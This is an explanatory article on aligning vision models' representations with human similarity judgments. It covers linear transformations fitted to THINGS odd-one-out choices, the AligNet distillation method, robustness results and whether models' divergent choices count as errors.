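A network may choose differently from people because it lacks the information they use, or because it has that information but gives it too little weight. Researchers try to tell which by leaving the network unchanged and changing only how they compare its representations. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths proposed an early version of this method in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). They kept a network's features and learned only the features' weights from human similarity judgments.

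Later studies use a linear transformation, which replaces each representation x with

x′ = Wx + b

Here W is a square table of numbers and b is a list of numbers added at the end. For a ViT-B, W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. The same W and b apply to every image. A computer adjusts them to make the following quantity as small as possible over n human choices:

(1/n) Σ −log q(human choice) + λ‖W − aI‖²

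In the first part, q is the softmax probability that the transformed representations give to the image people picked, and this part is small when q is high. The second part is a penalty, in which I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and a is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and aI. If W equals aI and b is zero, the transformation multiplies every number by the same constant, so no choice changes. The penalty therefore keeps the new representation close to the old one, and λ sets its strength.

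For example, the invented network picks the cat because its surface weight is 2 and its mammal weight is 1. A transformation that multiplies the mammal number by 1.41 and divides the surface number by 1.41 swaps the two weights, so the starfish becomes the odd one out. If the network had computed only the surface number, the fox and the starfish would have identical representations, and no transformation could make the fox closer to the cat than the starfish is.

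In the *Nature* preprint, Muttenthaler and colleagues use a variant called uncertainty distillation, which replaces each human choice with three probabilities estimated by a statistical model of the THINGS choices. The first part of the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the estimated human probability of each image and q is the network's. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. The transformation therefore also learns which triplets people are unsure about.

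The table shows the transformation's effect on the base models. The transformation was trained only on THINGS, so the coarse-grained triplets from Levels test it on different photographs and judgments from different people.

| Base model | THINGS before | THINGS after | Coarse-grained before | Coarse-grained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (ImageNet labels) | 39.28% | 50.01% | 40.08% | 46.29% |
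| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 34.92% | 45.47% | 36.10% | 40.96% |
| ViT-L (ImageNet labels) | 34.84% | 44.40% | 35.45% | 41.84% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 46.75% | 56.80% | 52.44% | 57.82% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.24% | 60.51% | 57.38% | 66.09% |
| CapPa ViT-B | 40.58% | 61.04% | 42.99% | 66.73% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20% | 61.53% | 46.88% | 68.17% |
| SigLIP So400m | 44.24% | 61.70% | 50.24% | 68.03% |

On THINGS, a linear transformation took SigLIP ViT-B from about 30% to 85% of the way between guessing and the noise ceiling, and CapPa improved even more. These models seem to contain most of the information behind human choices but give it too little weight. The supervised ViT-B rose only from 5% to 36%, which was still lower than DINOv1 scored without a transformation. Its representation seems to lack much of the information people use, or at least a linear transformation can't recover it.

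DINOv1, trained on the same photographs without the labels, also gained about ten points and so stayed 11 points ahead of ViT-B. The photographs therefore can't explain why ViT-B scored lower, and the training with labels is the likelier cause.

But labels don't always have this effect. When Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues fitted linear transformations for the 2022 survey, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels reached 55.97%, about the same as SimCLR's 56.37%. Two versions of ViT-B trained on the same labels reached only 47.89% and 50.48%. Transformers trained on ImageNet labels therefore seem more prone to poor results after a transformation than supervised classifiers in general. The details of training may also matter, since two versions of ResNet-152 scored 50.74% and 56.04%.

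The transformation also lowered the scores of five of the eight models on fine-grained triplets, including all three supervised transformers. This is not surprising, because people judging THINGS triplets rarely have to compare things of the same kind.

### What the transformation can't prove

Since the transformation learns from human choices, a higher score doesn't show that the original network was organised in a human way. The transformation could also memorise which objects people pair, because it has nearly 590,000 adjustable numbers and there are only 1,854 photographs. To guard against memorisation, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues split the objects into two groups, fitted W on triplets from one group and tested it on triplets from the other. They discarded all mixed triplets, which left about 433,000 for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

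The test of uncertainty distillation may be slightly less strict, because the statistical model that supplies its probabilities was trained on choices about all the objects. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues suspected a small advantage of this kind in another of their tests. Such an advantage can't explain the large gains on Levels, which uses different photographs.

A network might do well even on new objects without representing "animal" as a category of its own, because a weighted sum of numbers for fur, eyes and grass might be enough to pick out most animals in photographs. If grass is part of the sum, the improved score depends partly on the background.

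A poor result is also hard to interpret. The layer may contain the information in a form that only a non-linear transformation can extract, and Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues list the lack of such transformations as a limitation of their study. The information may also be in an earlier layer. For ViT-B, the safest conclusion is that the penultimate layer doesn't contain the information in a simple form.

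### Which human concepts can be recovered

Some concepts are also easier to recover from a network's representations than others. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tried to predict each of 45 properties behind human choices from these representations, and measured success with R², the share of a property's variation that the prediction accounts for. For most networks, R² was above 0.7 for the properties that matter most in human choices and generally lower for less important ones. Food and animals were easy to recover, while sports-related and royal objects were hard, especially from ImageNet models.

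The result for animals is an example of information that a network has but underuses. Without a transformation, ImageNet models did worst on triplets that depend on an animal-related property, even though that property can be recovered from them. To find the odd one out among the fox, the starfish and the cat, though, a network would need a narrower property than "animal", such as being a mammal or having four legs.

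After a transformation, image-text models and the gigantic transformer did best on almost every concept. Their lead over ImageNet models was largest for sports-related and royal objects. ImageNet models did better on a few concepts, such as outdoor objects and powdery things.

A transformation fitted to THINGS also improved agreement with how people arranged the two sets of images on a screen, although it wasn't fitted to those arrangements. In the *Nature* preprint, SigLIP ViT-B's rank correlation rose from 0.277 to 0.735 on the set of 118 images and from 0.332 to 0.595 on the set of 144. ViT-B's rose less, from 0.056 to 0.225 and from 0.046 to 0.204. So the transformation captures something about human similarity that isn't specific to one task, and the gap between the two kinds of model appears here too.

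### Changing the broad arrangement alone

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues had penalised the size of W, which doesn't keep the new representation close to the old one. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues found that this badly disrupts narrow comparisons. They identified the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in the representation of a large CLIP model. After a transformation with the old penalty, only 12.2% of the photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. When they instead penalised W's distance from a scaled identity matrix, 73.7% did.

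Their own method, gLocal, adds a term to protect these neighbours. For each ImageNet photograph, it turns the similarities to all the others into probabilities, once before and once after the transformation, and penalises differences between the two. With gLocal, the nearest neighbour stayed the same for 76.3% of photographs. Agreement with people was almost as high as with the old penalty. The CLIP model originally scored 46.71% on THINGS, compared with 60.13% with the old penalty and 60.05% with gLocal.

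The two versions differed much more when the model had to learn new categories from five labelled examples each. Average accuracy fell from 67.71% to 47.62% with the old penalty but rose to 69.91% with gLocal. Human choices alone don't guarantee a more useful representation, and the narrow distinctions a network has learned are worth keeping.

These results support the argument from the loss by showing that the broad arrangement can change a great deal while most near neighbours stay in place. A training goal that depends mainly on near neighbours would therefore have little influence on whether the broad arrangement resembles the human one.

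For networks trained only on ImageNet, gLocal didn't consistently improve performance on other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the method works only if a network already contains the concepts people use, and that ImageNet models may lack them. The results for animals and food suggest that these models do contain some of them.

### Labels, photographs and text

The loss can't be the only cause, because the choice of training data also matters. Muttenthaler and colleagues think the number of categories is crucial, and that networks trained on Ecoset did worse because it has fewer categories than ImageNet. Yet the Ecoset networks were mostly ahead on coarse-grained triplets, where having fewer categories should arguably hurt the most.

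Results from training on the edition of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories give mixed support. After a transformation, one mid-sized transformer scored 50.48% when trained on the usual edition and 56.49% when trained on the bigger one. A small transformer improved from 48.31% to 56.60%, but a large one stayed at about 51%. The bigger edition also has more photographs, so the improvements may not come from the extra categories. A cleaner test would keep the photographs the same and merge some of the labels.

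Neural collapse doesn't predict that more categories would help. With 21,000 categories, the ideal cosine would be even closer to zero, and cats would still be no nearer to dogs than to trucks. Perhaps a network that has to separate more kinds of thing needs to keep more of their properties, which a transformation can then use.

Training on text helps, but it isn't necessary. The gigantic transformer learned from about 30,000 labels and reached 61.18% after a transformation, as high as the best image-text models. DINOv2 learned without labels or text and reached 60.51%. All three kinds of model trained on much more varied data than ImageNet provides, and I think this is the most likely shared reason for their scores.

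More data of the same kind may not close the remaining gap. The image-text models in the 2022 survey learned from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but all scored 60% to 61.5% after a transformation, compared with a ceiling of about 67%. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues suspect that improving substantially will require additional forms of supervision.

Image-text models contain so much of the relevant information that it is odd they give it so little weight. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Image-text pairs may contain too little information about how broad categories relate, or the texts may contain enough and the contrastive loss may fail to use it. CapPa is evidence against blaming the contrastive loss alone, because it was trained to write captions and gained even more from a transformation than SigLIP did. But captioning models are usually trained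 with cross-entropy over words, which penalizes writing "truck" for a cat no more than writing "dog".

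## What happens when models are trained on human choices?

Training vision models on human-like choices brings their odd-one-out accuracy close to the noise ceiling. The largest attempt is AligNet, the method Muttenthaler and colleagues introduce in the *Nature* paper. It retrains the model itself, whereas a linear transformation only changes how researchers compare a finished model's representations.

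The simplest approach, continuing a model's training on the 4.7 million THINGS choices, fails because THINGS has too few images, Lampinen and Greff explain. A powerful model quickly overfits, memorising those images, and loses much of what it could do before. AligNet therefore uses the human choices to adjust one model, the teacher, which then picks the odd one out in millions of new triplets. Other models, the students, learn from the teacher's choices.

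### How AligNet works

The teacher is SigLIP So400m with a linear transformation fitted to the THINGS choices, which raises its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.24% to 61.70%. The team computed the teacher's representations of all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to cluster photographs with similar representations.

They then made ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For example, a triplet could have a fox and a cat from a cluster of mammals and a starfish from a cluster of sea creatures. Three photographs drawn at random would nearly always show unrelated things.

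The teacher answers a triplet with three softmax probabilities, so its answer also shows how close the choice was. The photograph from the other cluster will often get the highest probability, but it doesn't have to.

Each student starts as an ordinary base model, such as DINOv2 or ViT-B. A computer adjusts all of its internal settings to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/B) Σ_s Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

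In the first part, p_k is the teacher's probability for image k and q_k is the student's. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for one triplet, and the outer sum averages it over a batch of B triplets. In the second part, θ stands for the student's current settings and θ* for those of the base model it started from. This part penalises differences between the two, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

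Suppose the teacher gives the starfish a probability of 0.7, the cat 0.2 and the fox 0.1. The invented network with a mammal weight of 1 and a surface weight of 2 gives them 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, so its divergence from the teacher is about 0.51. Swapping the weights would reduce the divergence to about 0.006.

A statistical model summarises the THINGS choices, the teacher's transformation learns from that summary, and the students learn from the teacher. The students are therefore never trained directly on human answers, and they also learn any errors the teacher makes about what people find similar.

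### Agreement with people

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven students before and after training. The last four rows are rank correlations with people's arrangements and ratings.

| Test | Base models | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| THINGS triplets | 34.84–51.24% | 59.44–62.54% |
| Levels, coarse-grained | 35.45–57.38% | 65.70–68.60% |
| Levels, fine-grained | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% |
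| Levels, class-boundary | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% |
| Arrangements of 118 images | 0.041–0.492 | 0.739–0.751 |
| Arrangements of 144 images | 0.046–0.464 | 0.656–0.665 |
| Ratings, mixed objects | 0.092–0.479 | 0.663–0.707 |
| Ratings, single categories | 0.221–0.474 | 0.447–0.524 |

On coarse-grained triplets, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 22 points to 3. The students also became similar to one another in how they arrange images. This is expected because all seven learned from the same teacher, so it isn't separate evidence that they have found the human arrangement. Their agreement with people on Levels and on the arrangements is better evidence, since neither the teacher nor the students learned from those answers.

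With AligNet, ViT-L went from the worst base model on coarse-grained triplets to the best, scoring 68.60%. AligNet raised ViT-B's THINGS score to 60.45%, while a linear transformation raised it only to 45.47%. ViT-B seems to have learned things from the teacher that its own representation lacked or held in a form that a linear transformation couldn't use. AligNet made much less difference to image-text models on coarse-grained triplets, where CapPa scored 66.73% with a linear transformation and 66.06% with AligNet. On fine-grained triplets, AligNet did help CapPa, which scored 60.21% instead of 53.07%.

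Comparisons within a category improved less evenly. DINOv1's fine-grained score didn't change. In the similarity ratings, AligNet improved agreement for animals and automobiles, but Muttenthaler and colleagues saw no clear difference between their methods for fruits, furniture and vegetables. They suspect that THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles. If they are right, the method helps mainly with the kinds of objects that the human choices cover well.

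The photographs in Levels come from ImageNet, so the students may have trained on some of them. Born and colleagues' test doesn't have this problem, because its photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, which AligNet didn't use. On their triplets, AligNet raised ViT-B's accuracy from 38.6% to 57.9%, SigLIP's from 47.1% to 57.1% and DINOv2's from 53.6% to 57.7%. The gain was again largest for ViT-B, the supervised classifier.

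Several of AligNet's authors also worked on that study, and no independent team seems to have repeated the training.

### How the distances change

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how far apart pairs of ImageNet photographs were before and after training. They used relative distances, because doubling every distance would leave the arrangement the same. The table gives changes in standard deviations, and a negative number means that a kind of pair moved closer together relative to the average change. The last column is for a ViT-B whose teacher was the original SigLIP, without the transformation fitted to human choices.

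| Pair | Example | ViT-B after AligNet | ViT-B with unadjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category | Two golden retrievers | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Same basic category | Golden retriever and poodle | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| Same superordinate category | Poodle and owl | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Different superordinate categories | Owl and truck | +0.4 | −0.1 |

Training with AligNet moved photographs closer together in the model's representation the more closely they were related in the category hierarchy. Lizards, which lay near some plants and fruits in the base ViT-B, moved towards other animals. Living things also moved closer together and away from non-living things. All these changes were larger in the later layers of the network.

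The unadjusted teacher had the opposite effect within categories, moving things of the same kind, such as two golden retrievers, further apart. The two columns come from slightly different statistical analyses, but the difference is too large for that to matter. The difference is also surprising, because the human choices in THINGS include hardly any comparisons between things of the same kind.

Lampinen and Greff write that the students come to follow human conceptual hierarchies "without being explicitly supervised to do so". Nobody gives the students a list of categories, but the training does carry information about the hierarchy, because two photographs in each triplet come from the same cluster and the teacher's probabilities indicate how closely all three are related. The result shows that students can learn this structure from triplets, which is a weaker claim than that it emerges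 by itself.

### Asking people to judge the disagreements

In an experiment near the end of the supplement, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether people side with the AligNet model when it differs from a model trained without human choices, which higher agreement scores don't show. They compared the AligNet version of ViT-B with the version trained by the unadjusted teacher and, within each ImageNet category, looked for the pairs of photographs on which the two models disagreed most. They kept 100 pairs that the AligNet model treated as much more similar than the other model did, and 100 for which the reverse was true.

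Then 49 people rated how similar each pair was in meaning, from 1 to 5. Each of them gave higher ratings, on average, to the pairs that the AligNet model had treated as more similar. Across the pairs, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.641 for the AligNet model and −0.122 for the other model. The second correlation isn't reliably different from zero.

This is good evidence that AligNet changes more than a benchmark score, since the ratings came from new participants and concerned narrow comparisons that THINGS barely covers. But participants were told to ignore superficial visual features, which people may use in the ordinary odd-one-out task. Under the usual instructions, they might have rated some of the pairs that the other model treated as similar more highly. The contrast also looks sharper than it would on ordinary pairs, because the pairs were selected for strong disagreement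 between the two models, so if people side with one model, the other is bound to do badly.

The supplement shows pairs of photographs of golf carts, red pandas and tape players that the AligNet model grouped closely and the model without human choices kept apart. The photographs differ in ways such as style, pixelation and whether they are in colour or black and white. Muttenthaler and colleagues cautiously suggest that the model without human choices may rely more on superficial features.

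### What the human choices add

AligNet students learn from a large, capable teacher on ten million carefully chosen triplets. This training might help even if the teacher had not been adjusted to human choices, so students of an unadjusted teacher serve as a control. The table compares them with the base models and the AligNet students.

| Student | THINGS: base | Unadjusted teacher | AligNet | Coarse-grained: base | Unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
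|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.28% | 49.97% | 59.44% | 40.08% | 58.82% | 67.09% |
| ViT-B | 34.92% | 47.47% | 60.45% | 36.10% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
| ViT-L | 34.84% | 49.30% | 60.75% | 35.45% | 57.75% | 68.60% |
| CapPa ViT-B | 40.58% | 46.97% | 62.11% | 42.99% | 53.55% | 66.06% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 46.75% | 47.91% | 60.56% | 52.44% | 55.86% | 65.70% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.24% | 49.49% | 62.13% | 57.38% | 49.37% | 68.56% |
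| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20% | 46.44% | 62.54% | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.47% |

The human choices add 9 to 16 points on THINGS and 8 to 19 points on coarse-grained triplets. They account for all of DINOv2's improvement, since the unadjusted teacher made that model worse. But a good part of the improvement in supervised classifiers doesn't come from human choices. For ViT-B, the unadjusted teacher alone produced about half of the gain on THINGS and almost two thirds on coarse-grained triplets.

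Oddly, all seven students of the unadjusted teacher scored higher on THINGS than the teacher, which scored 44.24%. The way the triplets were chosen may partly explain this. Repeatedly comparing two photographs from one cluster with one from another trains a student to distinguish broad groups, which ordinary training mostly neglects.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) supports the idea that broad groups matter. In the study, small networks similar to AlexNet learned to sort images into between 2 and 64 broad classes, derived from another network's representations or from raw pixels. Their representations came to resemble human similarity judgments, even though they weren't trained on odd-one-out choices. Reducing the representation of an ordinary 1,000-class network to its main dimensions didn't have the same effect, so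 coarse training seems to do more than simplify a representation.

The human choices matter much less for one-shot classification, in which a model learns each new category from a single labelled photograph. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the teacher and the training method. Adjusting the teacher to human choices improved the result in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but usually only slightly.

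The researchers also trained DINOv1 and SigLIP ViT-B directly on THINGS with many settings. In almost every case, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the base model. Accuracy on THINGS stayed below that of the AligNet students, a clear sign of overfitting.

But the small number of images may not be the whole reason. When the team cut the number of ImageNet images or triplets to as little as a hundredth, AligNet kept most of its one-shot benefit. A hundredth of ImageNet is about 13,000 photographs, only seven times as many as in the THINGS task. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention two other possible reasons. Direct training used random triplets and single human answers, while AligNet uses cluster triplets and the teacher's probabilities. In a separate test, random triplets gave clearly worse one-shot results than cluster triplets. Training a student on the 1,854 THINGS photographs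 with cluster triplets and the teacher's probabilities could separate these causes.

### Does agreeing with people make models more robust?

Lampinen and Greff say that making models more human-aligned also makes them better vision models overall. The results mostly support this, but the size of the benefit depends on the task and the base model.

In the one-shot tests, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its representations. They tested four models on ten collections of photographs, and AligNet improved the result in 32 of the 40 cases. DINOv2 improved most on Pets, a collection of cat and dog breeds, where its accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original level.

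AligNet's most consistent gains were on BREEDS, a set of four tests on which it improved every model. In each test, the training and test photographs show different kinds of the same thing. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. The gains fit the change in distances, because a classifier trained on some breeds should recognise others more easily if the model's representations of dogs are close together.

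ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. AligNet raised accuracy on it by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5 in the models the main paper reports. The gains were smaller on corrupted photographs, such as noisy or blurred ones (1.8 points on average), and on artistic renditions, such as sketches and sculptures (1.4 points). The SigLIP models got slightly worse on both.

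SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, still improved in most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests. On the altered versions of ImageNet, its performance barely changed or got worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as a teacher in future work. A student that is already strong may have little to learn from an older teacher, so the method may help the best current models less than it helped older ones.

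The *Nature* preprint also describes the improvements as comparable to state-of-the-art methods designed for robustness. The comparison holds for adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist images altered to fool it. An adversarially trained ViT-B scored 8.8% on ImageNet-A, and a supervised ViT-B scored 15.2% after AligNet. But a CLIP model of the same size scored 50% without any such training. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier survey and don't always seem comparable with the AligNet results. On corrupted images, the survey's ordinary ViT-B scored 34.3% and the AligNet version scored 72.3%. Given the average gain of 1.8 points, most of that difference probably comes from how the two teams ran the test.

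It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from agreeing with people. The supplement doesn't give BREEDS or ImageNet-A scores for students of the unadjusted teacher. The teacher itself improved on BREEDS when the team trained it on its own triplets, so the gains can't come only from copying a stronger model. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this and similar results as suggestive evidence that the human part of the data matters more here. But the choice of triplets could also explain these results, and only that missing control would distinguish these explanations.

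Training a model to agree with people isn't enough to make it good at vision. One network started with random weights and learned only from the teacher's answers in AligNet. On THINGS and BREEDS, it did almost as well as students that had first been trained as ordinary vision models. But in the one-shot test on ImageNet, it scored about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP ViT-B.

Robustness doesn't guarantee agreement with people, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers built to withstand tiny changes to an image, of at most 4 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Classifiers could meet that standard and still have very different category boundaries from people. This kind of robustness is narrower than the kind BREEDS measures, but the result shows that researchers have to measure agreement with people directly.

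### Other uses of human judgments

Before AligNet, Fu and colleagues introduced DreamSim (2023), which fine-tunes vision models on human judgments of how similar images look. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), later work found that DreamSim models were better than unadjusted models at counting objects, retrieving images of a particular item and dividing images into regions. Different kinds of human judgment can apparently help with different tasks.

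Born and colleagues found that AligNet still does not capture the effect of context. They added a network that computes a weighting from the image in the middle of the display, which brought all three AligNet models to between 67.2% and 68.7%. With the same network, the original SigLIP reached 68.2%, so AligNet contributed almost nothing to that model's score. The original ViT-B reached only 53.9%, about 13 points below its AligNet version. Retraining again seems to matter most for models that lack the relevant information, while models that have it mainly need a different weighting.

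Agreement with people on broad comparisons may also make models easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared how well people could interpret six vision models. Interpretability was strongly related to the models' agreement with people on coarse-grained similarity, but not to their performance on other tasks. Six models provide only weak evidence. It would be more convincing if the same model became easier to interpret after AligNet training.

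### Do surface features lose their hold?

The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* describes the retrained models as grouping objects "by meaning, not just by looks". The distances between images follow categories more closely after retraining, but they don't show which features of a photograph determine its new position.

A student model could learn to place lizards near dogs by recognising eyes and legs. It could also learn that photographs with grass or leaves often show animals. Either would bring its answers closer to the teacher's, because the teacher's answers are based on the same photographs, backgrounds included. The training doesn't test whether an answer would stay the same on a different background.

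The golf carts and red pandas are the closest thing to evidence in the supplement, but they are a few selected examples, and the comparison is with another retrained model rather than the base model. The researchers also tested how models compare small distorted patches of images, using only the early layers. No score changed by more than two points. This suggests AligNet leaves early visual processing mostly intact, but it is weak evidence about how much colour or texture counts in the final representation.

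Recognition of redrawn images improved by only 1.4 points on average, which also suggests that the training didn't greatly reduce reliance on texture. A sketch of a dog has the dog's shape but not the texture of its fur, so a model that relied much less on texture should recognise sketches much better. The test is indirect, though, because redrawn images differ from photographs in many other ways.

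The usual direct test gives a model images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the standard score as

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

Nobody seems to have published this score for AligNet models, and it would need careful interpretation if someone did. A model that gives 60 correct shape answers and 30 correct texture answers on 100 images has a shape bias of 0.67. So does a model that gives 10 and 5, even though it recognises neither the shape nor the texture in the other 85. The same paper also shows images in which the supposed texture contains recognisable shapes, a problem Burgert and colleagues had raised too.

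A better test for odd-one-out choices would be to edit the backgrounds or colours in image triplets and compare how often the base model, the student of the unadjusted teacher and the AligNet student change their choices. If the AligNet student changed its choice least often, that would support the idea that training on human choices reduces the influence of surface features. The AligNet models are public, so this test would take fairly little work.

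People's answers could also be more specific. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), researchers asked people to pick the odd one out both overall and by a named visual aspect, then used the answers to train a similarity measure that takes a text prompt. Answers like these could show whether a model's overall choices are closer to people's overall choices or to their choices by colour. THINGS doesn't allow this comparison because each person gave one answer and no reason for it.

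## Are the models wrong?

Lampinen and Greff write that people strongly agree on many triplets where the models "get it wrong". They call the choice of the cat incorrect in one place, but in the caption for the same picture they write that models "make a different choice". The wording matters because the odd-one-out task has no answer key. A low score shows that a model disagrees with people, but showing that it made a mistake requires a further argument.

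### The case for "different"

Muttenthaler and colleagues let participants in Levels choose by meaning or by appearance, so someone who paired an orange fox with an orange starfish would have followed the instructions. It would be odd to call the same choice an error when a model makes it.

People sometimes choose by colour and shape. Models seem to weigh such properties differently, but the instructions don't make any one set of weights correct. Born and colleagues cite the philosopher Nelson Goodman for the view that similarity has no single definition. A fox and a starfish, for example, can be alike in colour but different in anatomy.

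Most models' choices are also hard to treat as answers, because the models are never asked which image is least like the other two. Researchers infer ViT-L's choice, for example, from representations that work well for a different purpose, telling categories apart. A mismatch with people's choices doesn't make those representations mistaken. This argument doesn't apply to Gemini, which received the question in words and answered it.

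### The case for "wrong"

A model can fail at what its users need even if the task has no correct answer. Suppose someone searches a photo collection for pictures similar to one of a fox, and the starfish comes up before the cat. Most users would call that a bad result, but a designer looking for matching colours might be pleased. Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on what it is for. Lampinen and Greff have in mind uses where a model should organise pictures as people do, and their word is defensible for those uses.

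Researchers also treat some human choices as errors, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with the check triplets in Levels. But each check triplet had two images from one category and one from another, and the team selected these triplets partly because models also gave the answer with high confidence. So the checks justify calling an answer wrong only for the easiest triplets, on which most models already agree with people. The fox, the starfish and the cat wouldn't have qualified because they belong to three different categories.

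Calling a model wrong makes more sense the more people agree. If all five participants pick the starfish, a model that picks the cat has missed something obvious to all of them. If three pick the starfish and two pick the cat, the model still loses the point on Levels, even though nobody would call the two participants who chose the cat wrong. Comparing the model's three probabilities with the split among participants would be fairer, though five answers give only a rough idea of that split.

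### Tasks with a correct answer

Some odd-one-out tasks have correct answers, so people can be wrong too. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind, MOCHI. In each set of three images, two show the same object from different angles and the third shows a different object, which is the correct answer. In some trials, people instead saw one image and picked which of two others showed the same object.

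The benchmark has over 2,000 image sets, and more than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials. The images are of four kinds:

- colour photographs of real objects and invented shapes on a white background
- black-and-white animals, chairs, planes and faces on random backgrounds, such as a chair floating above a mountain range
- everyday objects such as lamps and cars, without any surface texture
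- computer-generated nonsense shapes

Bonnen and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect result gives 100%. MAE, in the last row, is a self-supervised model that learns to fill in hidden parts of photographs.

| | Rescaled score |
|---|---|
| People | 78% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 44% |
| DINOv2, base version | 32% |
| CLIP, average | 29% |
| MAE, average | About 0% |

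With three images to choose from, a score of 78% on this scale means about 85% of answers are right, and 44% means about 63%. The largest DINOv2 scores 12 points higher than the base version but has about thirteen times as many parameters.

Bonnen and colleagues also helped the models by training a simple classifier for each image set, using similar sets, to tell whether two images show the same object. This worked clearly better than the usual method of picking the pair with the most similar representations. Participants, by comparison, had six practice trials with feedback.

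People's average scores ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the kind of trial, and they took longer on the trials they found harder. Much of their advantage over the models may come from having more time. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw the images for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as models. With more time, people can move their eyes and compare objects part by part, whereas these models process each image once.

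In *Evaluating view-invariant place recognition in humans and machines*, Kong, Bonnen and Epstein (2025) ran a similar test with places, using 1,260 street panoramas of New York City from Google Maps. Each trial had two views from one panorama and one view from another. The matching views pointed up to 90 degrees apart. At 90 degrees they no longer overlapped, so looking for the same shopfront in both didn't help.

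The researchers compared ninety people, who had up to ten seconds per trial, with DINOv2 and ResNet-18, a small classifier. People were more accurate than both models when the matching views were 60 or 90 degrees apart. The table gives people's average lead in standard errors, which measure how much the lead could vary by chance. A lead of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

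| Angle between matching views | People's lead over ResNet-18 | People's lead over DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 6.4 standard errors | 5.9 standard errors |
| 90 degrees | 5.2 standard errors | 2.7 standard errors |

People's lead over ResNet-18 may partly reflect how the problems were chosen. Kong and colleagues picked 50 problems per angle to cover the whole range from those ResNet-18 nearly always solved to those it nearly always failed, and people were ahead mainly on the problems where it did worst. Including problems because a model fails them makes such a lead likely. DINOv2 wasn't used to choose the problems, so comparing people with it is fairer. Problems that were hard for ResNet-18 also tended to be hard for people (correlation 0.65).

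In both studies models make mistakes in the ordinary sense, but neither study tests whether models group kinds of thing as people do. In MOCHI's set without surface texture, both objects always come from the same class, so a trial might have two views of one lamp and one view of another. A model could place lamps next to mushrooms and still get this right, as long as the two views of the same lamp were closest. Placing foxes near cats doesn't help a model match two views of a chair. A model can therefore agree with people about kinds of thing and still be bad at matching views of an object. CLIP, for example, rarely differs from people on THINGS triplets with a clear answer, yet it averages only 29% on MOCHI.

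MOCHI uses random backgrounds and untextured objects, but it also changes the viewpoint. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether a model chose by surface features, since either the background or the new angle could have caused the error.

### When the other pictures change the answer

Similarity also depends on what else is in view, as when a lipstick draws attention to the redness of a tomato. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 against treating similarity as a distance, partly because of such context effects. His other reason was that people may find one thing more like another than the other way round, while a distance is the same in both directions. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can still predict human judgments very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context.

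The model that Born and colleagues published in April 2026 follows this idea. They trained it on a 2021 dataset by Brett Roads and Bradley Love, in which people picked the two images, out of eight, that were most like a central image. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets. Each triplet contains the two chosen images and one unchosen image, and the unchosen image counts as the odd one out.

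The model first applies a linear transformation to each image's representation and rescales the result to length 1, which gives a vector x̃. The similarity of images i and j, with image c in the centre, is

s(i,j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ

Here A_c is a matrix of weights that a small network computes from the centre image. If A_c were the identity matrix, the formula would give the ordinary cosine similarity. In the invented network with two numbers per image, a wolf in the centre might raise the mammal weight, and a tangerine might raise the surface weight. The fox would then pair with the cat when the wolf is in the centre and with the starfish when the tangerine is.

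The table compares this model with a version that has the linear transformation but uses the same weights for every display. Both versions learned from the same human choices.

| Base model | Same weights for every display | Weights from the centre image |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 59.5% | 68.5% |
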